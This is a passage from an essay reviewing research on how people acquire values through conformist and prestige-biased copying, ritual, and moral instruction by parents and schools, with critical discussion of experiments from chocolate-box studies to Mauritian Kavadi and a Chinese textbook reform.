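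The same team then tested whether children would give up something that already worked. In *Children Conform to the Behavior of Peers* (2014), two-year-olds learned that one section of the box gave chocolate, and then saw three other children get chocolate from a different section. With their first ball, 12 of 18 children switched to the section the others had used, compared with 2 of 12 chimpanzees and 2 of 12 orangutans. In a follow-up with 72 children, one demonstrator was as persuasive as three, which we would not expect if children were copying the majority. Children switched more often when the demonstrators stayed in the room, so they seem to have switched partly for social reasons.

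Adults provide better evidence. Muthukrishna and colleagues showed 74 people, mostly students, between two and six lines and paid them to pick the longest. Participants chose alone, saw what the others in their group had actually chosen, and then chose again. They followed the group more when there were more lines. The researchers estimated that someone who saw 80 percent of the others choose a particular line had a 59 percent chance of switching to it when there were two lines, and almost a 100 percent chance when there were six. This is sensible, because about half of a group would pick either of two lines by chance, whereas half of a group agreeing on one of six is probably a sign that it is the longest.

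The researchers concluded that 97 percent of participants had a conformist bias in this experiment, and 91 percent in another that used only two lines. These classifications depend on their assumption that a person would be equally likely to accept or reject an option when its support was at the level expected by chance, which is 50 percent for two lines. When they pooled everyone's choices, however, people were equally likely to accept or reject one of two lines when its support was 75 percent. A 59 percent chance of following an 80 percent majority also fails the strict definition, because it is less than the majority's share.

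People might still have the bias but also give some weight to their own judgment. *The forces at hand* (2026), which uses simulations to study how learning affects evolution, treats these as separate settings. One controls how much attention a learner pays to others, and the other applies Boyd and Richerson's equation to the resulting mixture. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to an 80 percent majority and to a coin flip of their own. The mixture is 0.65, and with a conformist setting of 0.5 the equation raises it to about 0.68, so this learner follows the majority only 68 percent of the time despite having a conformist bias. The line experiment may have found people like this, but it is hard to tell them apart from people who have no such bias and copy when they are unsure.

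### The case that it is mostly ordinary copying

Researchers often look for conformist bias by plotting how likely people are to copy a behaviour against how common it is. Unbiased copying gives a straight line, and conformist bias gives an S-shaped curve. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, showed that the curve can appear without the bias. In one simulation, a hundred individuals copied at random from the same five demonstrators. Five people are more likely than a hundred to agree by chance, so whatever was common among them spread faster than its share of the whole population would predict. The curve also appeared when everyone had a slight preference for one of two behaviours.

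Acerbi and colleagues accept that people copy majorities disproportionately in some experiments, including the one with the lines. But participants in these experiments learn how everyone chose just by looking at a screen. In ordinary life, they would have to watch many people and keep count, and they usually have other information too. For example, children stop following the majority when a smaller group seems to know more or when the minority's option is better.

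Research in an everyday setting supports the critics. In *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, people saw cards with either writing or drawings and could make their own. They copied what they saw roughly in proportion to how common it was. They also slightly preferred writing, and the researchers calculated that this preference would gradually raise the share of written cards to about 80 percent, even if the first display had only drawings. So a group can become more alike without conformist bias. But a shared preference would push every group in the same direction, so it can't explain why groups become different.

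Popes provide a much longer record. A new pope chooses a name, usually one that earlier popes have used, and *Quo nomine vis vocari?* (2026) compares the whole sequence of names with models of copying. In the conformist models, a name's chance of being chosen depends on its frequency raised to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, a name that is twice as common is four times as likely to be chosen. Powers between about 1.4 and 2 fit the early part of the sequence reasonably well but are too conformist for recent popes. Models that favour rare names mostly fail the test, but in some periods they pass and the conformist models don't. The objection from Acerbi and colleagues applies here too, since popes may have chosen common names to honour particular predecessors they admired, which would be prestige bias.

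It is also unclear whether the tendency to follow majorities is innate. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025) argue in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* that people learn it from experience. In one experiment, 285 people repeatedly chose between two coloured squares while seeing which square others had picked. For some participants the majority usually picked the more rewarding square, and for the rest the minority did. When everyone then got two new squares, 92 percent of the first group followed the majority on their first choice, compared with 30 percent of the second.

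In their model, people learn how much weight to give other people's choices through a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which also describes how a cue gains value. The weight rises when following the crowd makes money and can become negative when it loses money. This fits Heyes's view that people build much of their social ability from general learning. But the group that had learned to trust the majority moved much further from 50 percent than the group that had learned to distrust it. The participants probably arrived with some preference for majorities, either inborn or learned because majorities had usually been right before.

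### Why prestige would guide learning

Copying the majority is a poor way to learn a rare skill. If one hunter in a camp of thirty is much better than the others, a boy who hunts the way most of them do will become an average hunter. Henrich and Gil-White (2001) argue in *The evolution of prestige* that once our ancestors could learn from one another, natural selection favoured those who could recognise successful people and copy them.

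After picking the best hunter, the boy still has to spend time near him, and the hunter gains nothing from a follower who scares off the game. So learners evolved a tendency to flatter and defer to the people they wanted to learn from, which gave those people a reason to keep them around.

Other people can then use this respect to decide whom to copy. A newcomer who doesn't know how to judge a hunter can still easily see whom the others listen to, and copy that person. Jiménez and Mesoudi, in *Prestige-biased social learning*, describe such attention as an indirect cue that serves as a shortcut when people can't judge competence for themselves. Copying someone because they show signs of success, such as wealth, and copying someone after watching how well they work are two other strategies.

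Prestige differs from dominance, which rests on aggression and fear. A healer and an armed bully may both get the best seat at a feast, but people visit the healer by choice and avoid the bully when they can. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* reports that, in studies in industrial and small-scale societies, prestige and dominance are both effective ways to gain rank and are largely independent of each other. One person can have both, such as a war leader who frightens some people and inspires others.

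Among the Tsimané of Bolivia, prestigious men had more children and more allies and got their way more often in group disputes, according to research cited in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (Morgan, Watson and colleagues, 2026). These are correlations, and having many allies may also bring prestige.

### Testing prestige bias in children and adults

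Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), in *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, tested whether children would learn from an adult just because other people had watched her. Twenty-three children of about four saw a video of two adults playing with a toy in different ways. Two bystanders watched only one of the adults, for ten seconds, without smiling or nodding. The children then saw each adult alone, using a new toy, choosing a drink or naming an object. The odds that a child would copy an adult were 2.37 times as high if the bystanders had watched her (95 percent confidence interval 1.22 to 4.58), so the children copied the watched adult roughly 60 percent of the time.

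The effect appeared for the toy and for food and drink combined, but not for the names of objects. The separate results are very imprecise because there were so few children. For the toy, the estimated increase in the odds was 8-fold, but the data were consistent with anything from almost no effect to a 59-fold increase.

A second experiment with 48 children gave a clearer result about food and tools. Some children saw bystanders watch a woman use objects such as crayons or building toys, and others saw bystanders watch her eat and drink. The experiment then tested whether children copied her choice of food or her way of getting a sticker out of a machine. They copied her about 69 percent of the time when the test matched the kind of activity in the video, but only about 52 percent of the time, no better than chance, when it didn't.

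The children didn't seem to know why they had chosen as they did. Fewer than half named a woman as the one the bystanders had watched, and only about half of those answers were right. The children also had no particular wish to play with the woman the bystanders had watched. This makes it less likely that they copied her to please someone, though Chudek and colleagues point out that they can't tell from these results whether natural selection favoured the bias for its own sake.

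Adults rely more on prestige when they know less about how accurate others have been. Morgan and colleagues put 800 people in groups of ten and asked them to judge whether a picture had more blue or more yellow dots. After answering, each participant picked a group member to copy, knowing how often others had copied each member (their prestige) and how accurate each had been recently. Participants gave prestige over three times as much weight as accuracy when they could see accuracy on only one previous picture, but less than half as much weight as accuracy when they could see it on ten.

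Prestige was a worse guide to accuracy when people relied on it most. In the groups with the least information, members whom others often copied were not clearly more accurate than the rest. Those who copied them had also had little information when they made their choices. In the groups with more information, prestigious members were more accurate.

Outside the laboratory, some studies find that people with more prestige know more, while others find no link. Ethnographers don't often mention prestige when they describe how people acquire skills.

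### Respect as a shared wish with local standards

Status is a good test case for the claim about culture, because the desire for it seems to be widespread but the ways to get it vary between societies. In a 2015 review, Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland argued that the desire for status, meaning respect and voluntary deference, is a fundamental human motive. This desire may be part of what Byrnes calls Approval Reward. Chudek and colleagues mention wealth, fancy ornaments and the size of a person's yams as signs of success in different societies, and hunting skill brings status in many others.

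Consider two communities, one on the coast and one in the hills. Each has an excellent sailor and an excellent reciter of poems. On the coast, people have copied the sailor nine times and the reciter four times. In the hills it is the other way round. In the model that Morgan and colleagues use, the weight a learner gives to someone (ignoring how far away they are) is:

weight = (1 + P)ˢ

P is the person's prestige, here the number of times others have copied them, and s is how strongly learners respond to prestige. In the experiment with the dots, s was about 2.76. On the coast, the sailor's weight is 10^2.76, or about 575, and the reciter's is 5^2.76, or about 85. A girl who chooses between them in proportion to these weights has about an 87 percent chance of following the sailor. In the hills, she would have the same chance of following the reciter.

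Each choice also affects the next one. If the girl on the coast copies the sailor, the sailor's count rises to ten, and the next child has about a 90 percent chance of copying the sailor too. Children with the same wish for respect will spend their days in boats in one community and learning verses in the other.

The sailor's early lead could have had a practical cause, such as a coast full of fish, or it could have been luck. In simulations by Morgan and colleagues, everyone was equally skilled, and the beliefs people copied didn't affect how well they did. Even so, when s was 1.5 or higher and distance didn't matter, the whole population ended up deferring to one person.

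Usefulness probably limits what a community can lead people to admire. In Henrich and Gil-White's account, people defer to those who have something worth learning, so a community should usually respect skills that are useful there, such as growing large yams or hunting, which feed people. Chance can more easily determine which poem people admire than whether they admire a hunter who always comes home without food.

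### Do people copy ends, or only techniques?

If the coastal girl moves to the hills, where nobody cares about boats, she might give up sailing without regret. That would mean sailing was only a way to get respect, and her community had changed her beliefs about what brings respect. If she misses it and sails alone on a lake, sailing has become an acquired incentive. There is good evidence that people copy techniques and public behaviour from majorities and prestigious people, but much less evidence that they copy ends.

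Most experiments were not designed to test whether copying others changes what people want. The two-year-olds already wanted chocolate, and the adults who judged lines and dots wanted money. Both groups copied others to learn how to get what they wanted.

Food choices seem closer to ends. In Chudek and colleagues' videos, each woman made a disgusted face at one drink and happily took the other, and the children then said which drink they thought was yummier. But a child who picks the drink that the watched woman liked may only believe that it tastes better. To show that the child's preference had changed, the researchers would have needed to let the child taste both drinks and see whether the preference lasted.

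Children also seem to distinguish between questions that a majority can settle and questions that it can't. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes a 2020 study by Pham and Buchsbaum of 250 four- and five-year-olds, who relied on the majority more when learning a word than when learning what made something happen. Common usage determines what a word means, whereas common belief doesn't change what causes an event. Norms are more like words in this respect, so we might expect majorities to be especially influential in teaching them, though a child can learn a norm without caring about it.

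Children sometimes go along with a majority without believing it. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes an experiment by Corriveau and Harris in which children accepted a group of adults' wrong answer about which line was longest. But they trusted their own eyes when they had to choose the longest strip to build a bridge for a toy rabbit, a task the same mistake would have spoiled. In another experiment, four-year-olds conformed more when they had to answer aloud than when they could point in private.

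Pointless actions make a better test, because nobody needs them to get the reward. In *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, adults copied useless steps in opening a box when most demonstrators had used them. When demonstrators were evenly split between the efficient and inefficient methods, the adults chose the efficient one. They also dropped the useless steps once they thought the experiment was over, so they had not come to value the steps for their own sake. In earlier research, children often kept performing such steps after the experiment had supposedly finished. They may have come to value doing it "properly", or they may have thought the steps were necessary.

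Prestigious people can influence values outside the laboratory. *Prestige and gender role ideology*, a study of young men in Tanzania, reports that respected elders and men from the city influence men's beliefs about the proper roles and rights of women and men. But communities also reward men who conform to these beliefs and punish those who don't, so copying may be only part of the explanation. A young man may also repeat an elder's opinion without sharing it.

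Copying someone's aims would be a case of imitative incentive learning. The best evidence for this kind of learning is still the experiment in which children worked for plastic discs after watching other children receive them. Researchers could repeat it and vary how many children receive discs, or have bystanders watch only some of those children. If children then worked harder for the discs that most others had, or that a watched child had, the biases toward copying majorities and prestigious people would apply to what people want as well as to what they do. What an admired person gives up for an aim might also matter, since sacrifices that show sincerity, which researchers call credibility-enhancing displays, may persuade people more than words do.

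## Ritual

Before eating bread, observant Jews pour water from a cup over each hand a set number of times and then say a blessing. Their hands should already be clean, so the purpose isn't to remove dirt. Communities teach their children many rituals like this, which some researchers think help attach people's feelings to particular groups, symbols and gods.

*Watch me, watch you* (Wen, Willard and colleagues, 2020) defines rituals as conventional procedures with no intuitive or observable causal link between people's actions and the result they hope for. A ritual has a fixed form that people repeat, although one person may go through an initiation only once. According to *The Social Functions of Group Rituals* (Watson-Jones and Legare, 2016), people performing a ritual focus more on the procedure than on any product.

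This separates ritual from technique and from habit. A surgeon who scrubs to kill germs is using a technique, and would switch to a better soap. A person who always washes the left hand first has a habit. It may be as rigid as any ritual, but nobody else prescribed it and nobody will mind if it changes.

Whether people see a practice as ritual or technique can depend on what they know. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, describes cooks in the Americas who add wood ash to maize. The ash releases niacin, a vitamin that prevents pellagra, a serious disease. When researchers asked about the ash, the cooks said it was just their custom and wasn't necessary. But a child who decided the ash was unnecessary and left it out would eventually have made the family ill.

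### Why children copy needless steps

Children usually copy even the visibly unnecessary steps in what they are shown, which psychologists call overimitation. Chimpanzees don't overimitate, according to *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*.

In a 2007 study, Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil tried to train children aged 3 to 5 out of copying useless steps. An adult tapped a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid to get a toy, and praised the children for pointing out that the feather was silly. The children then watched an adult open unfamiliar puzzle boxes using both useful and useless steps. They still copied the useless ones, even after the experimenters told them to do only what was needed. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an object as part of how it works.

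Ben Kenward's 2012 study suggests this can't be the whole explanation. Forty-eight children aged 3 and 5 watched an adult carry out tasks that included an unnecessary step, and then saw a puppet skip that step. Most protested, much as children do when a puppet breaks the rules of a game. They protested even when the puppet had already reached the goal without the step. A child who thought the step was physically necessary should have been surprised that the puppet succeeded, but these children seem to have thought the puppet should have done the step anyway.

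In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) tested 94 children aged 5 to 8 with familiar objects that were easy to understand. The older children copied more of the unnecessary actions, which is further evidence against the idea that children copy such actions simply because they misunderstand what causes what. Some researchers think children do this because they want to be like the person they are watching, which *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* calls the affiliative account. However, *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high levels of overimitation in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment and had no interaction with the person they copied. People probably copy an action first without much thought, then settle on a practical or social reason for it.

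Cristine Legare and colleagues link overimitation to ritual by showing that children copy more exactly when an action looks conventional. In a 2013 experiment, some children heard the actions presented as a convention and then saw two people perform them in unison. These children copied closely and gave explanations such as "I had to do it the way they did it," according to Newswise's *Young children quickly adopt ritualistic behavior study shows*. Children who heard about the goal and then saw one person act were more likely to ignore the exact sequence, and some said they could do whatever they wanted.

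*An experimental examination of object-directed ritualized action in children across two cultures* describes another experiment, in which children aged 3 to 6 watched adults handle blocks and pegs. In the ordinary version, the blocks ended up on particular pegs. In the ritual version, the actions achieved nothing, since everything finished where it had started. The children copied the ritual version more faithfully and explained what they did by appealing to convention.

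Watson-Jones and Legare argue that this is why rituals can survive for so long with little change. Someone who understands how a fish trap works can improve it, but nobody can tell which part of a blessing makes it work, so it is safest to copy all of it. This explains how the procedure persists, but not why anyone would come to love it or what it honours.

### How ritual might change what people want

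Rituals may attach strong feelings to whatever is at their centre. The sociologist Émile Durkheim argued about a century ago that people in an excited crowd feel lifted out of themselves and credit this feeling to the emblem in front of them. The emblem then works rather like the cue that rats learn to want after it has repeatedly come before sugar. Singing and dancing together fit this account well, but painful initiations don't, because pairing an emblem with pain ought to make people avoid it. Watson-Jones and Legare report that joyful and painful rituals both seem to bind groups together, and that nobody knows whether they do so in the same way. Perhaps people come to associate the emblem of a painful rite with relief, or with pride at having got through it.

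In 2009 Joseph Henrich proposed that ritual also persuades the people who watch it. People can say things they don't believe, so learners who believed everything they heard would be easy to manipulate. Henrich argued that people evolved to look for credibility-enhancing displays, actions that someone would be unlikely to perform without holding the belief they express. Such a display need not be painful. A person who says that a mushroom is safe and then eats it has given one, and eating it does them no harm if they are right.

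Made-up numbers can illustrate how much difference a display could make. Suppose a girl thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an elder believes in a god, and that otherwise he is pretending. If 90 percent of believers and 80 percent of pretenders praise the god aloud, hearing him do so should raise her estimate that he is sincere from 50 to only 53 percent. If half of believers but only 5 percent of pretenders would fast for a week, seeing him fast should raise it from 50 to 91 percent.

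Watson-Jones and Legare cite evidence that fits this idea. Religious communes with more demanding rituals lasted longer, and religious men in an Israeli kibbutz who took part in public ritual cooperated more in an economic game than secular men did. But strict communes may have attracted more committed people. The findings also fit an older theory that people use demanding rituals to judge which members they can trust as partners, whereas Henrich's theory is about how convictions spread to new people.

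The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse gives more weight to repetition. His *Modes of Religiosity* (2004) distinguishes religions built on frequent, calm rites from those built on rare, intense ones. People who hear the same creed every week learn it as general knowledge, like the alphabet, and soon notice when a preacher departs from it. A terrifying initiation leaves a vivid memory of one night and of the people who were there. Frequent ritual should therefore be better at fixing a doctrine in memory and rare ritual better at binding a small group, though Whitehouse thought that too much repetition bores people. People can also recite a doctrine without caring about it.

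### Pain and giving in Mauritius

The best-known field study of these ideas took place in Mauritius during Thaipusam, a Hindu festival. Some worshippers perform a rite called Kavadi. They have needles and skewers put through their skin, carry heavy bamboo structures and drag carts attached to them by hooks for over four hours, and then climb a mountain barefoot to the temple of the god Murugan. Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues (2013) compared these performers with onlookers who walked beside them and with people who attended a session of singing and collective prayer.

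The study involved 86 men, 19 of them performers, according to Aarhus University's *IMC Researchers Published in Psychological Science*. Each man received ten 20-rupee coins for completing a survey, which UConn Today's *The Puzzle of Extreme Rituals* puts at roughly two days' wages for an unskilled worker. He could then anonymously give away as many of the coins as he liked. In ScienceNordic's *Extreme rituals enhance social cohesion*, co-author Andreas Roepstorff reports that the performers were more willing to give to the temple than the men at the prayer session, and that the onlookers gave most of all. Among both performers and onlookers, men who reported more pain gave more.

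Henrich's theory would predict the onlookers' generosity, since they watched a very convincing display. But Patheos' *Extreme rituals promote prosociality* (2014) notes that the onlookers were often relatives of the performers and had undergone the rite themselves. Most of them presumably believed in Murugan long before that day.

Self-selection is a serious problem for the rest of the comparison too. Men chose whether to have hooks put in their backs, and those who did may already have been more generous or more devoted to the temple. *Painful and extreme rituals enhance social cohesion and charity* (Dolan, 2013) reports that the researchers controlled for age, religiosity and temple attendance. That helps, but two men who attend equally often can differ a lot in devotion, and the more devoted one might both choose more needles and give more coins.

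Later work suggests that believers see the rite differently from other people. Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues (2025), in *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius*, asked 369 Tamil and Christian Mauritians to assess the costs and benefits of taking part in Kavadi or going on a hike. Tamils, whose community performs the rite, rated its physical costs lower than Christians did, and its material costs and benefits higher. If people take part because they already expect the god to reward them, the ritual is partly a result of what they value.

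Random assignment can avoid this problem, and *The Martyrdom Effect* comes closer to it with five experiments on pain and giving. In one, people could contribute real money to a common pot. They gave more when they expected that contributing would hurt, although the pain didn't change how much they thought others would give. So suffering for a cause can probably make people more generous toward it, even if self-selection explains part of the result in Mauritius. The experiments involved no ritual, though, and a charity run could have the same effect as a procession.

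It is less clear that performing a painful rite makes someone a better person in general. In *The Effects of Extreme Rituals on Moral Behavior*, Mitkidis, Ayal and colleagues (2017) measured honesty with a die-rolling task and found that an extreme ritual made onlookers, but not performers, more honest. Perhaps the performers felt they had already done their share, which could also explain why the performers in the 2013 study gave less than the men who walked beside them.

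*Mourning ritual participation, subjective well-being and prosocial behaviour among the Luhya people*, a 2025 study from Kenya, found that people who had taken part in traditional mourning rituals scored much higher on helpfulness and cooperation than people who had not. It describes this as an effect of the rituals, but people who are close to their neighbours are also more likely to attend rituals mourning them.

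### Beads and wristbands

Experiments with children avoid some of these problems because researchers can invent both the group and the ritual. Nicole Wen did this at after-school programmes in Texas. She reported the results in a 2015 thesis, *Ritual increases children's preferences for in-group members*, and published them with Patricia Herrmann and Cristine Legare in 2016. Wen put 71 children aged 4 to 11 into a yellow group or a green group and gave them matching wristbands. Over two weeks, each group met six times for ten minutes to string beads.

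In the ritual condition, an adult wearing the group's colour led the children through a script. The green group touched a green star to their heads and strung it, clapped three times and strung a circle, and so on. Then they took all the beads off and did it again. In the control condition, the children had the same beads and wristbands and also heard that they were playing the way their group does, but they could string the beads however they liked.

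Afterwards, children in the ritual condition more often favoured their own group when handing out privileges and more often chose to keep the things that marked them as members. They didn't think worse of the other group. Since all the children belonged to a group, membership alone can't explain the difference.

*Watch me, watch you* uses video of 60 of the same children, so it adds new measurements but isn't an independent replication. Children in the ritual condition spent about 2 percent of their time showing their beads to others in their group, compared with 1 percent in the control condition (p = 0.043). They also spent about 2 percent of their time looking round at the other group, compared with about 1 percent in the control condition (p = 0.002). The researchers coded four minutes of each session, so 2 percent is about five seconds.

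These differences could have more mundane explanations. The script required the children to hold up their string at the start, which may have added to the time they spent showing things. The two groups in the ritual condition also clapped at different moments, so some children may have turned round because they heard clapping behind them.

A bigger problem is that all the ritual sessions took place at one site and all the control sessions at another. Wen and colleagues did this so that children wouldn't tell each other about the two versions, and the same company ran both after-school programmes in the same way. But any other difference between the programmes could have produced the result. In the video sample, the children at the ritual site were about a year older on average, and 77 percent of them were economically disadvantaged, compared with 54 percent at the other site.

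Even if the ritual condition did cause the difference, it may have done so only because the children moved in time with one another. Watson-Jones and Legare report that synchronised movement can increase cooperation and trust, although the results are mixed. A third group that did something useful in unison, such as sanding planks to a beat, would have helped to separate the effect of ritual from the effect of synchrony.

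Experiments with adults had similar results. Nicholas Hobson and colleagues found that people trusted another player more if that player shared an arbitrary ritual with them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Group Rituals Can Make Us Biased Against Outsiders*, this bias did not appear when the ritual was very simple or when people had performed it only once, so effort and repetition seem to matter. Together, these studies make it fairly likely that shared ritual strengthens attachment to a group, though probably not by much when the ritual is new and has no meaning.

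### Waiting for sweets

Ritual might also affect how well people control their drives. Rybanska, McKay and colleagues (2018), in *Rituals improve children's ability to delay gratification*, studied 210 children with an average age of nearly 8. Of these, 107 lived in Slovakia and 103 in Vanuatu, a Pacific island nation where ritual is much more prominent. In two of the study's three conditions, children left class twice a week for three months to play games that demanded attention, memory and self-control, such as starting and stopping on a signal and then doing the opposite.

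Children in both conditions played the same games but heard different explanations. In the ritual condition, they were told that it had always been done this way, or that the rules must be followed. In the instrumental condition, they were given reasons, for example that the game would help them learn to dance. A control group stayed in class.

At the end, each child could eat one sweet straight away or get three after waiting 15 minutes, though the children weren't told how long the wait would be. Children in the ritual condition waited longest and the control group gave up soonest. In a comparison of the ritual and instrumental conditions, the version of the games a child had played accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in waiting (η² = 0.16). The ritual group also did better on a test in which children had to touch their toes when told to touch their heads. Results were similar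 in the two countries, and country explained less than 1 percent of the variation in waiting.

Rybanska and colleagues think copying a ritual exactly is good mental exercise, because the child has to remember arbitrary details and resist the urge to improvise. In their statistical model, better self-control skills account for 0.28 of a total effect of 0.48. But they didn't measure how exactly the children copied, and they tested these skills with only one task. The researcher who supervised all the sessions also knew which condition each group was in. Three months of hearing that rules must be followed may instead have made the children more likely to obey an adult who asked them not to touch a sweet.

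Either way, the children became more able or more willing to hold out for more sweets, which is not evidence that ritual changes what children value. They wanted sweets before the study, and they waited because they still wanted them. The change could still help a community pass on its norms, since a child who can resist a sweet may also find it easier to keep a fast.

### The group or the object

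Most of this evidence concerns attachment to other people. It is much weaker evidence on whether ritual makes people value the thing the ritual is about. In Mauritius, the gifts went to Murugan's temple, so they could reflect devotion to the god or loyalty to the people who worship there. The survey answers are also hard to interpret. Men who had taken part in the painful rite were more likely to describe themselves as Mauritian rather than Hindu, which would be surprising if the rite mainly tied them more closely to a Hindu god. The researchers suggest that in a mostly Hindu country, a public Hindu festival can feel like a national occasion.

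Changing a group's symbol is one way to separate the two attachments. If a country adopts a new flag, a citizen who cared about the old one only because it stood for the country should soon care as much about the new one. Someone who still can't bear to throw the old flag away has come to value the object itself. This works like the devaluation test with rats, with the country in place of the sugar. None of the ritual experiments included such a test. Wen's study could have included one by letting the children trade their wristbands for nicer ones after the groups had broken up.

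The most direct evidence about objects comes from Rohan Kapitány and Mark Nielsen, who studied how adults judge objects that somebody has handled in a ritual-like way (2015, 2016). People tended to see these objects as more special and more desirable than physically identical ones. This happened even though there was no group to belong to, so it looks like a small change in what people value. But someone who sees a stranger bow to a cup may reasonably guess that the cup is worth something, in which case only their beliefs have changed.

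The form of a ritual also doesn't determine what people will come to value. The green children touched stars to their heads while the yellow children touched hearts, and either group could have learned the other's routine just as easily. A boy watching a Kavadi procession can see that the men are sincere, but someone has to tell him who Murugan is.

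## Moral education by parents and schools

Parents and teachers do much of this telling. They also make children practise good conduct, praise them for it and punish them when they misbehave. Each method is supposed to attach a feeling to something, but not always to the same thing. A child might come to value something new for its own sake, or might only learn how to stay out of trouble.

### Practice, reasons and punishment

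Suppose a boy eats the last piece of cake, which his parents had saved for his sister. They could make him serve everyone else first at every meal from then on. They could point out that his sister is crying because of what he did. Or they could send him to bed without dessert the next day.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle recommended practice, arguing that people become just by doing just things and brave by doing brave things, much as builders learn by building. He thought practice should teach people to take pleasure in the good act itself. Turning down a second helping shows the virtue of moderation, in his view, only if the person does it gladly rather than resentfully. He also thought that arguments do little for people whose upbringing hasn't taught them to enjoy the right things.

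It isn't clear why repeating an act should make anyone enjoy it, since people can brush their teeth every night for decades without coming to love it. A drilled habit can also be mistaken for an end. A boy drilled to serve his sister first might keep doing so out of habit, as animals keep pressing a lever after long training. Aristotle's question about pleasure is therefore a useful addition to the devaluation test.

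The psychologist Martin Hoffman favoured giving children reasons, especially through what he called induction, which means pointing out how the child's behaviour has affected someone else. In Hoffman's theory, even very young children get upset when they see another person upset. When a parent tells a boy that he made his sister cry, his distress turns into guilt. After many such episodes, just thinking about taking someone's share should make him feel a little guilty. Hoffman thought some pressure helps by getting the child to pay attention, but that a badly frightened child thinks only about what will happen to him. He also suggested that children remember the message longer than who delivered it, so it comes to seem like their own idea.

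Punishment attaches fear to something, but parents don't fully control what. A boy punished for taking other people's food may come to feel uneasy about taking it, or he may learn only that his parents punish him when they notice. Rewards can backfire too. In a 1973 study, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some preschoolers a certificate for drawing with felt-tip pens. A week or two later, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received no certificate or had got one as a surprise. But all the children already liked drawing, so the experiment didn't test whether rewards also backfire when a child has no interest in the activity.

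Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow (1994) argued that no method of discipline is best in general. They divided internalization into two steps, in which the child has to understand the parent's message correctly and then accept it. A toddler may not follow a long explanation, and a teenager may understand it but think it unfair. They thought children are more likely to accept a message if the parent's response seems to fit the offence, if they want to please the parent, and if they feel they made up their own minds.

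### Do children learn right and wrong from instruction?

Before Hoffman developed his theory, Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral development and believed that young children see all rules as commands from adults. In Kohlberg's account, a four-year-old thinks "wrong" means roughly "likely to get you punished". If so, instruction could presumably make almost anything seem wrong to a small child.

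Starting in the 1970s, Elliot Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, tested this by asking children about acts that hurt somebody, such as pushing a child off a swing, and acts that only break a convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school. He asked whether each act would still be wrong if the head teacher allowed it, or if it happened at another school or in another country. Children typically said that pushing would still be wrong because it hurts, but that pyjamas would be fine if the school permitted them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children make this distinction by their fourth birthday. Across 18 studies with 2,707 children, the difference between the two kinds of judgment was moderate and grew with age.

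Turiel thinks children work out moral rules for themselves. A girl who watches one child hit another can see the harm, and concludes that hitting is wrong. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this position constructivism and describes its central idea as that children aren't born with moral views and don't copy them from their parents. If Turiel is right, adults can teach children almost any dress code, but would struggle to convince them that it's fine to hit people for no reason.

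Religious children provide a test, because they learn both kinds of rule from the same authority. Larry Nucci and Turiel (1993) asked Amish-Mennonite and Orthodox Jewish children whether certain acts would be acceptable if God had made no rule about them. Most said working on the Sabbath would then be all right, but hitting and stealing would still be wrong.

But children could also have learned this distinction from adults. Judith Smetana, who worked with Turiel, observed that mothers tend to talk about the victim when a toddler hits someone, and about rules and order when a toddler makes a mess. By age four, a child has heard a great deal of both.

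The anthropologist Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt objected that Turiel's definition of morality, which covers harm, justice and rights, "does not travel well". In the 1980s, Shweder and colleagues interviewed children and adults in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar. Many of them thought it was seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish, or for an eldest son to get a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. They thought these acts would still be wrong if people changed the rule. Americans would probably treat both as matters of custom.

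Turiel and colleagues replied that people in Bhubaneswar might be applying the same principle to different facts. If someone believes that eating fish will inflame a widow's desires and offend her husband's spirit, the act has a victim. To rule this out, Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) interviewed people in Brazil and Philadelphia about stories in which nobody seemed to get hurt, such as a family eating their dog after a car had killed it. Poorer participants often said that such acts were wrong everywhere even though they harmed no one, while American college students mostly didn't.

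Both sides could be partly right. Children may need little instruction to see that hitting hurts and to object to it. But a community can apparently teach them to treat a food rule like the rule against hitting. An observant family might tell a child that pork is forbidden only to people of their faith, or that nobody should eat it. Instruction can also change children's beliefs about who gets hurt or whether a victim deserved it.

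### A new textbook in China

Between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces introduced a new high school politics textbook, in different years. The government wanted it to shape students' values and, in the education ministry's words, form "a correct worldview". *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students from 29 provinces who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. Some had used the new book, while others from the same province had started a year too early to get it.

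The researchers compared how attitudes changed from one year's students to the next in provinces that introduced the new book and provinces that kept the old one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one province introduced the book in 2008, and that trust in officials averages 3.0 out of 5 among students who started high school there in 2007 and 3.3 among those who started in 2008. In a province that kept its old book, it rises from 3.1 to 3.2. Trust in the first province would probably have risen by 0.1 without the new book, so the book's estimated effect is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

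Students who had used the new book trusted officials more, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. Most of these shifts were 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation, which measures how much students typically differ from one another. They were still present up to about three years after high school. But the book had no clear effect on national identity, and it didn't make students care more about the environment. If anything, they cared slightly less.

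Cantoni and colleagues think it unlikely that students were repeating what they had learned to write in exams, because no exam had a question about how much they trusted the police, and students' answers ranged from very low trust to very high. Trust in banks, charities and people in general didn't change, so the book hadn't just made students more positive about everything.

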